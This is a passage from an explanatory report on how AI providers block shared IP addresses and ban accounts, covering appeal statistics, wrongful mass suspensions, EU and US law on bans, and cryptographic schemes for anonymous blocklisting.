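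Neither teacher described any misuse. A limit on new accounts per address is a reasonable defence against account farms, but 25 students signing up at the start of a lesson look much like a small account farm. Other forum users suggested that the students use their phones' connections or sign up at home, which works only for students with enough mobile data or home internet.

Having an account doesn't guarantee access. A college teacher wrote in *Need help with you allowing access to my Artificial Intelligence class students* that only about half the class could log in to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although everyone had an account. The teacher suspected the site had mistaken traffic from the college's single address for an attack.

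Students in large residences can have similar trouble. CFRL Radio reported that students living at Fanshawe College in Canada were having problems with ChatGPT. The college said it did not block the service, and a technology analyst suggested that a security system might have misread unusual traffic on a large network. Nobody established whether such a system belonged to the college, OpenAI or another company.

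In a case outside AI, Kostanecki (2026) reported in *Wrocław Academic Computer Network IP addresses block* that a whole range of 65,536 addresses in the Polish city of Wrocław had lost access to a website that supports eduroam, the Wi-Fi service universities share. The range serves several universities, including a medical one.

Offices can lose access too. In August 2023, Troy, in *OpenAI access blocked*, told a mailing list for network operators that OpenAI had suddenly begun refusing requests from a corporate network that had long used its API. The error looked like the one for VPNs or unsupported countries, but Troy said the company ran no VPN service and had seen no attack traffic. OpenAI's *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* advises companies to check whether an error disappears on a phone's connection instead of the office Wi-Fi. This test can show that the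 office network is involved, but not whether the cause is a block by OpenAI or a fault in the company's own firewall.

People who depend on a public library have fewer options than office workers. OpenAI's advice to connect from another location doesn't help someone who has no other connection. Library visitors may also share a computer, so a provider that checked the browser fingerprint as well as the address would still be unable to tell them apart.

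There are probably many more cases than complaints, because a block often looks like an ordinary fault. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) describes a block that even a large network company found hard to recognise. In August 2022, an Austrian court ordered internet providers to block 11 of Cloudflare's addresses to stop people from visiting 14 websites. Thousands of unrelated sites used the same addresses, and people in Austria couldn't reach those sites for two days. Cloudflare first learned of the problem from customers' complaints and later learned the cause from news reports. The order blocked websites rather than their visitors, but the mistake was the same as treating everyone behind a visitor's address as one person.

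### Mobile networks and Wikipedia's blocks

Mobile networks rely heavily on shared addresses. Hsu and colleagues found that all the mobile traffic they measured in Mali came from massively shared addresses. Phones also change address easily, so a block may instead hit the next customer given the same address.

Wikipedia has dealt with both problems for years. Its administrators can block an address or a range of addresses from editing, though people using them can still read articles. *What's happening with proxy blocks?* (2022), from a series on the Wikimedia community's blog, explains that a T-Mobile customer could get an address in a different range just by turning the phone's connection off and on. Vandals could escape a narrow block this way, so administrators blocked every T-Mobile range, which also stopped all the carrier's honest customers from editing.

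*Proxy blocks* (2022), another post in the series, describes a customer behind carrier-grade NAT who uses a residential proxy network that also routes strangers' traffic through their connection. If Wikipedia detects the proxy and blocks the address, the other customers sharing it can't edit either. English Wikipedia has used a bot to find and block proxies since 2020, so an address may be blocked without anyone considering who else uses it.

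Only editors with a registered account can ask for an exemption. Wikipedia's IP block exemption page says that people who want to edit through a VPN or other anonymous proxy must also be trusted users, for example because they have a history of good edits. Newcomers can't build up that history while they are blocked. Wikispore's *Equitable edit access to everyone*, a Wikimedia movement proposal, says that long-term blocks can even prevent people from creating accounts where addresses are scarce. It focuses on sub-Saharan Africa, East and South-East Asia and the Pacific.

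An AI provider that blocked whole mobile address ranges would do more harm, because the people using those addresses would lose the entire service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes doing this.

### People who use VPNs for privacy or safety

Carrier-grade NAT customers usually don't know that they share an address, whereas VPN users have chosen to use a VPN. Misusers have an obvious reason to use one too, so it is reasonable for a provider to be more suspicious of VPNs. But VPN use is very weak evidence that any one user is a misuser. Suppose misusers are ten times as common among VPN users as among other users, at one in 1,000. An address shared by 5,000 VPN users would then have a 99.3% chance of having at least one misuser, although 99.9% of VPN users would be honest.

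Blocking a shared VPN address can also shut out journalists, people hiding their location from a violent former partner, and employees whose company requires a VPN. OpenAI's advice to turn off the VPN does little harm to someone avoiding geographic restrictions, but it could expose someone who relies on the VPN for safety. UNC's *Why You Might Be Blocked From Logging In* acknowledges that the university is more likely to block logins through third-party VPNs and Tor, an anonymity network, even when the person's intentions are legitimate.

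Suspicion of VPNs also affects people who don't use them. In *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting* (Lewis, 2025), a network engineer answers an operator whose carrier-grade NAT addresses had suddenly been labeled "VPN" or "proxy". Most of these addresses served between 32 and 256 customers each. Lewis wouldn't be surprised if the labeling companies' algorithms couldn't distinguish carrier-grade NAT from VPNs. Cloudflare's results suggest that a good classifier usually can, but not every company has one.

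This kind of error might explain a complaint titled *Blocked from ChatGPT despite NEVER using a VPN*. A home broadband customer in the United States was told to turn off a VPN they didn't have, and the problem occurred on every computer in the home. Somebody else might have had the address before, or a device in the home might have been relaying traffic for a residential proxy, but the customer had no way to find out which.

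### Finding out how many people share an address

A provider can reduce this harm if it knows which addresses are shared. It can use a classifier like Cloudflare's, or count the accounts that log in from each address. But an account farm with 200 accounts at one address would then look like a block of flats and get more lenient treatment. Checking for variety in devices and active hours would help, although a careful operator can imitate that too.

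Internet providers could also publish the numbers themselves. Gasser, Bush and colleagues (2026), in *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths*, set out a standard format for this. An internet provider with 4,000 customers behind 256 addresses would publish this line:

`192.0.2.0/24,24,4000`

An AI provider could read the file and expect about 16 customers per address. The standard dates only from May 2026, and Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear whether many networks will adopt it. A dishonest network could also exaggerate its customer numbers. The standard's optional digital signature can prove who published the number, but not that it is true.

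### Adjusting the limits

Multiplying the limit by the number of users, the obvious way to use this information, would let a misuser draw far more flags without being noticed. For the 5,000 people in the earlier example, a limit of five flags a month would become 25,000. Their false flags would account for only about 500 of these, so a misuser could add more than 24,000 before the provider noticed. When Cloudflare introduced higher rate limits for shared addresses, it said it would raise them only conservatively, to avoid defeating their purpose.

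The provider could set a better limit based on the number of false flags it expects. If 5,000 honest people produce an average of 500 a month, and the flags are independent, the total will rarely exceed about 567. At that limit, the provider would usually notice a misuser who added 100 flags but usually miss one who added 50. Real traffic varies more than this, so the limit would need to be somewhat higher. When the total crosses the limit, the provider should also examine individual accounts, since the total doesn't show who is responsible.

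### Shorter blocks and milder measures

The harm from a block depends on how many people it affects as well as how long it lasts. Blocking a family of three for a week takes away 504 person-hours of access, while blocking 5,000 people for one hour takes away 5,000. A provider that uses the same block length everywhere therefore does much more harm when it blocks an address shared by many people.

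Blocks can also last longer than they need to. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists, mostly of addresses that had sent spam or attacks. On average, the lists removed addresses within three days if they were reassigned daily and within ten if they were behind NAT. But some stayed listed for all 44 days of the longer monitoring period, and one listed address had at least 78 users. The true number could be much higher, because the count included only people using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, at the same time.

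A short block still slows down automated attempts. If a provider blocks an address for an hour after every five tries, someone with a 1% chance of success per try would need about 20 hours on average instead of a few minutes. Neither a short block nor a long one works against a requester who can change address, but a long block keeps affecting people who can't easily change theirs. *Don't count me out* found that 87% of 2,230 users kept an IP address for more than a month.

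A provider can also use a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, instead of a block. If each of the 5,000 people spends ten seconds on one, they lose about 14 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours for a one-hour block. Challenges are good at stopping simple programs, but a person who types forbidden requests by hand will pass as easily as anyone else. Challenges also don't suit API customers, whose software can't solve them. Some office workers may never see the challenge because their company's network blocks it, and OpenAI tells companies to make sure that their networks don't block a Cloudflare address used for challenges.

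Ramanathan and colleagues recommend greylisting for uses such as spam filtering, where accuracy matters. A mail server greylists a sender by temporarily refusing its messages. Legitimate mail servers try again later, but many spam programs don't. The closest equivalent for an AI provider would be to run an extra safety check on requests from a suspicious address, as OpenAI already does for some accounts. Honest people would then get their answers a little late instead of being blocked.

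### Source ports and IPv6

Each connection from a shared address has a source port, a number from 0 to 65,535 that helps the internet provider send the reply to the right customer. If the internet provider gives each customer a fixed set of ports, an AI provider could in theory block only one customer's ports. An address shared by 256 customers has about 256 ports for each, but one shared by 5,000 has only 13 for each. That isn't enough for modern browsing, so the internet provider has to keep reassigning ports, and blocking one customer's ports could affect a different customer within minutes.

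An AI provider also doesn't know how each network assigns its ports. Recording the port and exact time is still useful in serious cases, because the internet provider may be able to identify the customer from its records if the police ask.

IPv6 is a better solution where available. Hsu and colleagues found that only 5.6% of IPv6 traffic came from massively shared prefixes, although one large mobile provider in the United States and one in Indonesia appear to put many subscribers behind the same prefix. VPN users still share addresses under IPv6.

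Gasser and colleagues warn that blocking too large a prefix affects unrelated customers. Their files could also help with this problem by letting networks publish the size of the prefix each customer gets.

IPv6 is least available where people need it most. Worldwide, about half of the massively shared IPv4 traffic from internet providers came from networks that also offered IPv6, but in Africa less than 20% did.

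### Requiring people to log in

If everyone has to log in, a provider can attach flags to accounts and mostly ignore the address, so one person's misuse needn't affect others who share it. This is probably the most effective remedy for a chatbot, but nobody can then use the service without identifying themselves to some degree. The problem can also still arise at sign-up, when the provider knows only a newcomer's address, device and whatever contact details they give. The two classes that couldn't create ChatGPT accounts ran into trouble at this stage.

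A provider could let established accounts through from any address and apply extra checks only to new ones. If 4,900 of the 5,000 people at an address already had accounts in good standing, only the other 100 would be affected, and they could verify a phone number or complete a challenge instead of being turned away. A school could arrange accounts for a whole class in advance, so the provider would expect 25 sign-ups from one address on a Monday morning.

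## Notice, reasons and appeal

Someone who loses an account by mistake usually has no practical remedy except to ask the company that closed it to reconsider. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) and its earlier editions give worldwide totals for bans and appeals over four half-years. The table's last three columns are calculated from the first three. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

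| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Share of all bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

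Anthropic granted about 4% of appeals in late 2024 and about 3% throughout 2025, but the rate more than tripled in early 2026. At a rate of 3.3%, Anthropic would have restored about 13,000 accounts in that period instead of 42,000. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. A single faulty batch of 29,000 bans would explain the whole increase, but so would more lenient reviewers. Some appeals may also have become easier to decide because Anthropic began checking some users' identity documents that spring, and a passport can quickly show that Anthropic mistook an adult for a child.

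The growth in bans is just as hard to interpret. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, it had added its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. These additions can't explain the jump from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million, because Anthropic already listed them alongside the 1.45 million figure.

Appeals barely changed as a share of bans. If the extra ten million banned accounts had all been disposable ones whose owners never appealed, that share would have fallen to about 0.5%. Account farms might still explain the increase if they appeal too, which takes almost no effort when software fills in the form. The other possibility is that many of the new bans hit people who wanted their accounts back.

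### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

Let *w* be the share of bans that are mistakes, *a* the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, and *r* the chance that a reviewer recognises the mistake. If reviewers lift only mistaken bans, then:

share of all bans reversed = *w* × *a* × *r*

Anthropic publishes enough to calculate the left-hand side, but not *a* or *r*. If half of the wrongly banned people appealed and reviewers recognised 80% of the mistakes, the 42,000 reversals would imply about 105,000 mistaken bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only a tenth appealed and reviewers recognised half of the mistakes, the reversals would imply about 840,000, or 7.4%.

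Some banned users may not appeal because opening another free account is easier, because they don't know they can appeal, or because they assume nobody will read what they write. An overturned ban wasn't necessarily a mistake either, since a reviewer may give a real violator a second chance.

Farms distort the overturn rate in a different way. Suppose they filed 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals and Anthropic rightly rejected every one. The other 98,000 appeals would then have succeeded 43% of the time, and the published rate of 10.6% would badly mislead an honest person deciding whether to appeal.

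Anthropic could measure its mistakes directly by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone had appealed. If they found 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. For the first half of 2026, that would mean between 114,000 and 342,000 wrongly banned accounts. That range is still wide, but much narrower than the one above.

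### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide totals for government data requests and for reports of child sexual abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but not for bans or appeals.

OpenAI publishes spreadsheets on its enforcement in the European Union, but they don't count the same thing as Anthropic's table. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the category for suspending a service includes warnings, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. The suspension count is therefore higher than the number of people locked out.

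According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, an automated system tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. Human reviewers typically identify the individual violations that lead to a ban. OpenAI cites a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test as evidence of accuracy, but that figure doesn't measure how many bans were mistakes.

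Google seems to publish nothing comparable for its AI products. No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, an anonymous compilation of official figures, lists no table like Anthropic's from Google or OpenAI. The site could easily have missed one, but a company that publishes such a table has little reason to make it hard to find.

Social media figures are a poor substitute. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reports that it approved 42% of users' appeals (3,488), but that total mixes disputes over single posts with disputes over whole accounts. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore unusually useful despite its gaps, and it would be unfair to conclude from it that Anthropic makes more mistakes than its competitors.

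### Suspensions that companies reversed in bulk

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI announced on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a timestamped copy of the announcements, shows that OpenAI posted this explanation at 3:19 p.m. and reported restoring access at 7:09 p.m. It was still repairing subscriptions and credits after that. OpenAI didn't say in these notices how many people it had locked out or what the fault was.

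The problem seems to have lasted less than a day for most of those affected, but some people who appealed quickly may have fared worse. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, described appealing at once, being rejected, and then seeing people who hadn't appealed get their accounts back. OpenAI's support team replied that it could not override or re-examine a final appeal decision, and acknowledged that this was frustrating, "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place".

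A representative later wrote that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension, and that specialists had reviewed the case manually. The fault may therefore not have caused Madbaron's ban. The rule is bad either way. If OpenAI rejects an appeal and then discovers that its own software caused the ban, the person who appealed shouldn't be worse off than someone who didn't. OpenAI could avoid this by reopening every appeal it decided while the fault was active.

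Even a successful appeal may not restore access. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported being told that a ban was an error and that access would return, but said it never did.

Google's mass reversal was different. In February 2026 it cut off customers who had connected outside tools, such as the AI agent OpenClaw, to Antigravity, its coding product. Google executive Varun Mohan said that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for everyone else and that Google had to act quickly, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site. The site also reported that customers lost their entire Google accounts, including YouTube. Google's support team described a narrower suspension in a reply that a customer posted in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. It covered Antigravity, Google's Gemini command-line tool and other services that used the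 same private connection.

On 27 February Google said it was welcoming back everyone it had restricted for using outside tools. Its staff announced a "system-wide automated unban" in a reply to asd_qi in the forum thread *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account*. But Google kept the rule, and PiunikaWeb reports that it added the names of forbidden tools to its FAQ. Many of these customers probably had broken the terms. Google's mistake was to impose a severe penalty for a rule it hadn't explained well, which better detection would not have fixed.

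The most recent wave of account bans is still unexplained. On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users reported losing their accounts without warning, including some who paid $200 a month. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a Chinese business news report, says that OpenAI directed people to its appeal form but gave neither a cause nor a total. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese AI news report, the complaints came mainly from people who had shared accounts, resold access or bought subscriptions through countries where they cost less. Others said they had done none of this. OpenAI may have been enforcing its terms against resellers, but nobody outside the company can tell how many uninvolved users also lost their accounts.

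### What fair treatment requires

A fair process would give the user notice, a specific reason, access to the evidence, a human reviewer, and a proportionate penalty with an end date. Providers usually reply that explanations teach attackers how to avoid detection, as Anthropic argued when it defended its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. This is a strong objection to some of these requirements but a very weak one to others.

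The case for secrecy is weakest for notice of a ban, because someone who can't log in already knows that something has happened. An email reveals only the provider's reasons, and those can be brief. OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons". A firm promise to notify people, except in cases such as an active police investigation, would have very little downside for OpenAI.

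Deciding what reasons to give is harder, because they can be more or less specific. If a provider tells an account farm that it matched the payment card its accounts share, the farm will change cards the same day. If the provider says only that it linked the account to one it had banned, the farm has to work out which link the provider found. An honest person can contest this less specific reason almost as easily. The provider should therefore name the rule, the product and the approximate date, but not disclose the detection method.

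Without a specific reason, people can contest the wrong thing. The notice asd_qi received mentioned only a violation of the terms of service. The developer guessed that Google had reacted to frequent changes of IP address, and explained at length why a proxy was necessary. A later message in the thread, apparently from the same person, mentions removing OpenClaw, so the first appeal may have addressed the wrong issue. By contrast, 机器之心 describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" over reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). The label was wrong, but the researcher knew what to dispute. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

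Showing people the evidence usually means showing them their own prompts. Attackers already know what they typed, so they learn little except which attempts the provider noticed. Showing the prompts can also quickly reveal that an account was stolen, because the owner will see prompts they never wrote. Evidence that links two accounts needs more care, because if the link is wrong, a provider that discloses it in full will give one person's address or card details to a stranger.

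Human review gives attackers no information, so the objection to it is cost. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 full-time reviewers for half a year, which a company of its size can afford. Farms could flood the system with appeals, so it would be reasonable to have software group near-identical ones and a person review each group once. The reviewer should see the conversation, not just the classifier's verdict, and shouldn't be the person who approved the ban.

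Proportion matters partly because a ban cuts people off from their existing work as well as from the model. People caught in the November wave lost access to old conversations, half-finished projects and work for clients. Letting banned people download their own files for 30 days would prevent much of this harm without letting them use the model, and the provider could withhold any dangerous files. When a threat looks urgent, the provider can suspend the account first and decide on a lasting penalty after a review.

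Putting an end date on a ban does little to help the misusers who worry providers most, because they can buy another account the same day instead of waiting. A permanent ban hurts people who would never try to evade it most, and it is especially hard to defend when nobody can reverse it, as with OpenAI's blocks on safety identifiers. When a human reviewer has confirmed a grave violation, the provider could set a date for a fresh review instead of promising to restore access.

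### The Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, already requires much of this from some online services in the EU. Its lightest duties apply to every intermediary, which roughly means a company that carries, stores or searches for other people's information. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have more duties. Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, have more still, although most small companies are exempt from the platform rules.

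| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediaries | Terms that explain any restrictions, including the use of algorithms and human review, and proportionate enforcement |
| 17 | Hosting services, including platforms | A clear and specific statement of reasons for a restriction |
| 20 | Online platforms | A free complaint system, open for at least six months after a decision |
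| 21 | Online platforms | Good-faith cooperation with certified outside dispute bodies |
| 23 | Online platforms | Temporary suspension, after a warning, of people who frequently post manifestly illegal content |

A statement of reasons under Article 17 must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, the rule the user broke, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. This is close to the compromise above, because the company must say whether it used automated tools but needn't describe the signals that triggered them. Under Article 20, a platform can't rely on software alone to decide complaints.

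Article 23 also deals sensibly with heavy users. When deciding whether to suspend someone, a platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, how serious they were and, where possible, the person's intentions. It must therefore distinguish three illegal posts out of three from three out of 3,000, as a good reputation score would. But the article covers only manifestly illegal content, and most AI bans are for breaking company rules.

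Outside dispute bodies can't force platforms to follow their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, describes cooperation as mixed in its *Transparency Report* (2025) and complains that some platforms don't share the content it needs to review a dispute. The Centre has an interest in getting more cases, but its complaint points to a real weakness, because a reviewer who can't see the conversation has little to go on except the company's account of it.

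### Which parts of a chatbot the DSA covers

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web as well as converse. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI must undergo independent audits every year.

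It is unsettled how far this reaches into ordinary conversations. In an example from Stan (2026), *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that the duty to assess "related systems" could cover the chat function.

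The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, but the rights to complain and to go to an outside body come from the rules for online platforms. The designation therefore matters less to someone who has lost an account than the headlines suggested. OpenAI might have to consider wrongful bans in its risk assessment, but that wouldn't give individual users a right to a hearing.

Some features do look like platforms. ChatGPT users can publish custom versions called GPTs, and OpenAI runs a public forum for developers. OpenAI's 2025 report covers both, along with search, ordinary ChatGPT and the video generator Sora 1. In it, OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, but its overview doesn't list them.

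Private conversations are harder to classify. ChatGPT saves them so that users can return to them, which looks like hosting, and a hosting service would have to give a statement of reasons when it bans someone for what they wrote. But a provider could argue that storage is only incidental to generating answers. Even if saving a conversation counts as hosting, Articles 20 and 21 wouldn't apply, because the conversation isn't shared with the public. Two people banned for the same text could therefore have different rights, depending on whether they typed it into a private chat or published it in a GPT.

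### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, avoids these disputes about categories because it applies wherever a company handles personal data. Article 15 lets people obtain the data a company holds about them. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but it must then usually let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

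Losing the tool and files someone needs to earn a living might be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but losing a free account used for recipes probably isn't. A provider can also stay outside Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but that person must have real influence over it. A reviewer who approves 500 bans an hour spends about seven seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to influence the decision.

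The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a misuse score that a cloud company calculates and a business then uses to suspend people without checking. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. AI providers could similarly object on security grounds, but they couldn't expect to make the final decision themselves.

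### The Dutch rulings against X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, tested several of these rights against X, formerly Twitter. In October 2023 he learned from other users that X had made his account harder to find in searches without telling him. Three months later, X acknowledged that one of his posts had triggered the restriction, which it had lifted after deciding that the post broke no rules.

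According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X on 4 July 2024 to answer Mekić's requests for data and information about automated decisions under Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. A day later, in a separate case, the court found that X had also broken the DSA. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first ruling he knows of on shadow banning and the duty to give reasons, and the first award of damages under the DSA. The court awarded Mekić $1.87 for the part of his paid subscription that he had lost.

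The sum was trivial, but the penalty was €4,000 a day, so 30 days of delay would cost €120,000. Pinsent Masons reports that the Amsterdam court later upheld penalty payments against X.

The court also held that a contract term letting X suspend a paid service for any reason and without notice was unfair to consumers and therefore not binding. X argued that its automated system was meant to stop the spread of child sexual abuse material, but *Shadowbanned on X*, a commentary on the case, explains that the court didn't accept this as a justification. The contract ruling may be the easiest part of the decision to apply to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on whether they count as platforms. However, it comes from one district court in a small claim, and courts elsewhere needn't follow it.

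### Contract and consumer law in the United States

American law gives a banned user no general right to reasons or an appeal. The Constitution's protections for free speech and due process bind the government, not private businesses such as AI companies.

That leaves the contract, which the company wrote. Terms of service usually allow the company to close accounts that break the rules, and often cap what it would owe for a mistake. A customer who loses a $200 monthly plan halfway through the month, along with client work worth $5,000, might recover $100 for the unused subscription, but the cap could well rule out the rest. Courts in most states also expect both sides to act in good faith, but they are reluctant to use that principle to limit a power the contract clearly grants.

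A user has a better case if the company broke a specific promise. ConductAtlas points out that OpenAI says only that people "may have the ability to appeal" in its usage policies. A user would find it hard to win a lawsuit over losing something that vague. Many social media companies have also defeated suits over closed accounts by invoking Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from some claims about other people's content. It is less clear whether Section 230 would protect an AI company that closed an account over private prompts.

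Consumer-protection law applies to how a company treats its customers, whatever the contract says. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Individuals can't sue under this federal law, but many states have similar laws that let them. A regulator is unlikely to pursue one mistaken ban, but would be much more likely to act if a company kept charging thousands of people after locking them out.

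### How the law treats a ban, an address block and a hidden change

The next table applies these rules to three measures. Several entries are predictions, because courts have decided few cases about AI accounts.

| | Account ban | Block on a shared IP address | Hidden prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Reasons, if the service counts as hosting; a formal complaint only for platform features | Usually no individual reasons for people without accounts | The provider's terms should disclose the practice; a right to individual reasons is doubtful |
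| GDPR | Access to data, and human review if an automated ban has a significant effect | A right in principle, but proving who used the address is difficult | Access to data, which could include a record of the change |
| EU consumer contract law | A court may reject a term that allows an unexplained ban from a paid service | Could help paying customers | Could help paying customers who got less than they bought |
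| US law | A refund claim, or more if the company broke a specific promise | Very little for a visitor with no contract | A possible deception claim if the company concealed something important to buyers |

The law handles address blocks poorly because most of the people they affect had no part in the misuse. Article 17 applies to restrictions based on what the user provided, and only when the company has the user's contact details. If 5,000 people share a blocked address, 4,999 of them may have provided nothing objectionable, and the provider may not know how to reach any of them. An access request is also difficult, because the record for that address describes all 5,000 people's activity, and giving it to one of them would breach the others' privacy. A public notice on the block page that states when the block expires and how to report a mistake would help these people more than a legal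 right they can't easily use.

Article 17 lists restrictions on the visibility of content, on payments, on accounts and on the service itself. If a company secretly weakens its answers to a user, that fits only the last category, perhaps as a partial suspension. Arguments based on contract and consumer law are stronger, particularly if the company advertises its best model and quietly delivers something worse. A general warning in the terms would weaken a claim of deception but might not defeat it, because few customers would understand from one sentence that it might apply to them.

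But these laws can help only once somebody suspects the change, and that is harder for a chatbot user than it was for Mekić. In the EU, the user can at least make an access request without proving anything first, and the company normally has a month to reply. The request should ask specifically for safety flags, scores and any instructions added to the user's prompts, since the company might otherwise send little more than the chat history.

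## Blocking repeat misuse without knowing who the user is

Most of the bans described so far rely on something that helps identify a person, such as an email address, a payment card or a passport. Anonymous blocklisting instead lets a service ban whoever sent a particular request without learning who they are.

The method depends on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a user prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A user can prove that none of the sessions on a service's blocklist are theirs without showing which sessions are.

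### Banning a session instead of a person

Tsang, Au and colleagues, in *BLAC*, describe the first system to do this without a third party who can unmask users at will. Imagine that Maria wants to use a chatbot whose provider has adopted it:

1. Maria enrols with a group manager, who may check her passport and gives each person only one credential. It contains a secret number, *x*, that even the manager doesn't know.
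2. When she opens the chatbot, the provider sends her software its blocklist. The software picks a random number *s* and makes a ticket (*s*, *t*), where *t* = H(*s*, service name)ˣ.
3. The software proves that Maria has a valid credential, that she used its secret number to make this ticket, and that she made none of the tickets on the blocklist.
4. The provider lets her in and stores the ticket with its log of the session.
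5. If a reviewer decides weeks later that the session broke the rules, the provider adds the ticket to the blocklist.
6. The next time Maria connects, her software recognises the ticket as hers and disconnects.

H is a hash function whose outputs are easy to raise to a power, but working out the power from the result is practically impossible. In a small example, the software divides each result by 23 and keeps the remainder. If Maria's secret number is 7 and H gives 2, then 2⁷ = 128, so *t* is 13. On her next visit H gives 3, and 3⁷ = 2,187, so *t* is 2. The two values of *t* have no obvious connection. But if the provider bans the first ticket, Maria's software can raise 2 to the power of 7, get 13 and recognise the ticket as hers. A user whose secret number is 5 gets 9 and can prove that the ticket isn't theirs. Anyone could guess a secret number this small, but the real system has about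 10⁴⁸ possibilities.

The provider never learns Maria's name or secret number from these exchanges, or which other sessions were hers, even after banning her. The manager knows that she enrolled but can't connect her to any visit.

The provider can forgive a user by deleting her ticket from the list. Tsang and colleagues also designed a version that blocks users only once they have a set number of tickets on the list. Setting that number to five would produce the five-flag cut-off from earlier examples, without the provider keeping a count for anyone.

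This design could also support anonymous appeals. Since users can prove that a ticket is theirs, a wrongly banned person could dispute one session without giving a name or revealing their other sessions. Someone whose OpenAI safety identifier is blocked currently has no such option.

The main problem is that logins slow down as the blocklist grows. On a desktop computer of the time, authentication took 0.06 seconds with an empty blocklist and 1.19 seconds with 400 entries, and each entry added about 0.27 KB of data. If the blocklist had an entry for each of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in early 2026, one login would take about nine hours on the same hardware and use about 3 GB of data. Today's computers are faster, and a limit of one credential per person would prevent many duplicate bans, but a large provider would still need a more efficient design.

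### Faster checks and delayed penalties

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) is much faster, but relies on two organisations not cooperating. The first sees a user's IP address and issues a pseudonym. The second sees the pseudonym and the service the user wants, and issues a day's supply of tickets. If the service complains about one ticket, the second organisation helps it recognise that user's later tickets, but the earlier ones stay unlinkable.

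A Nymble server could check a ticket against 500 blocked users in under a millisecond. However, the two organisations that run the system could identify users by pooling their records, and a ban lasts only until the end of a set period, such as a day. If pseudonyms are based on IP addresses, a ban can also block other people who share the address.

Later designs, such as Rosenberg, Maller and Miers's *SNARKBlock* (2021), removed the need for this trust and reduced the server's work. But Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShadowBlock* that removing a single SNARKBlock entry forces all remaining users to redo their proofs. This would be a serious drawback for a company like Anthropic, which reversed about 230 bans a day in early 2026. Deng and colleagues propose a design that lets users update their old proofs instead.

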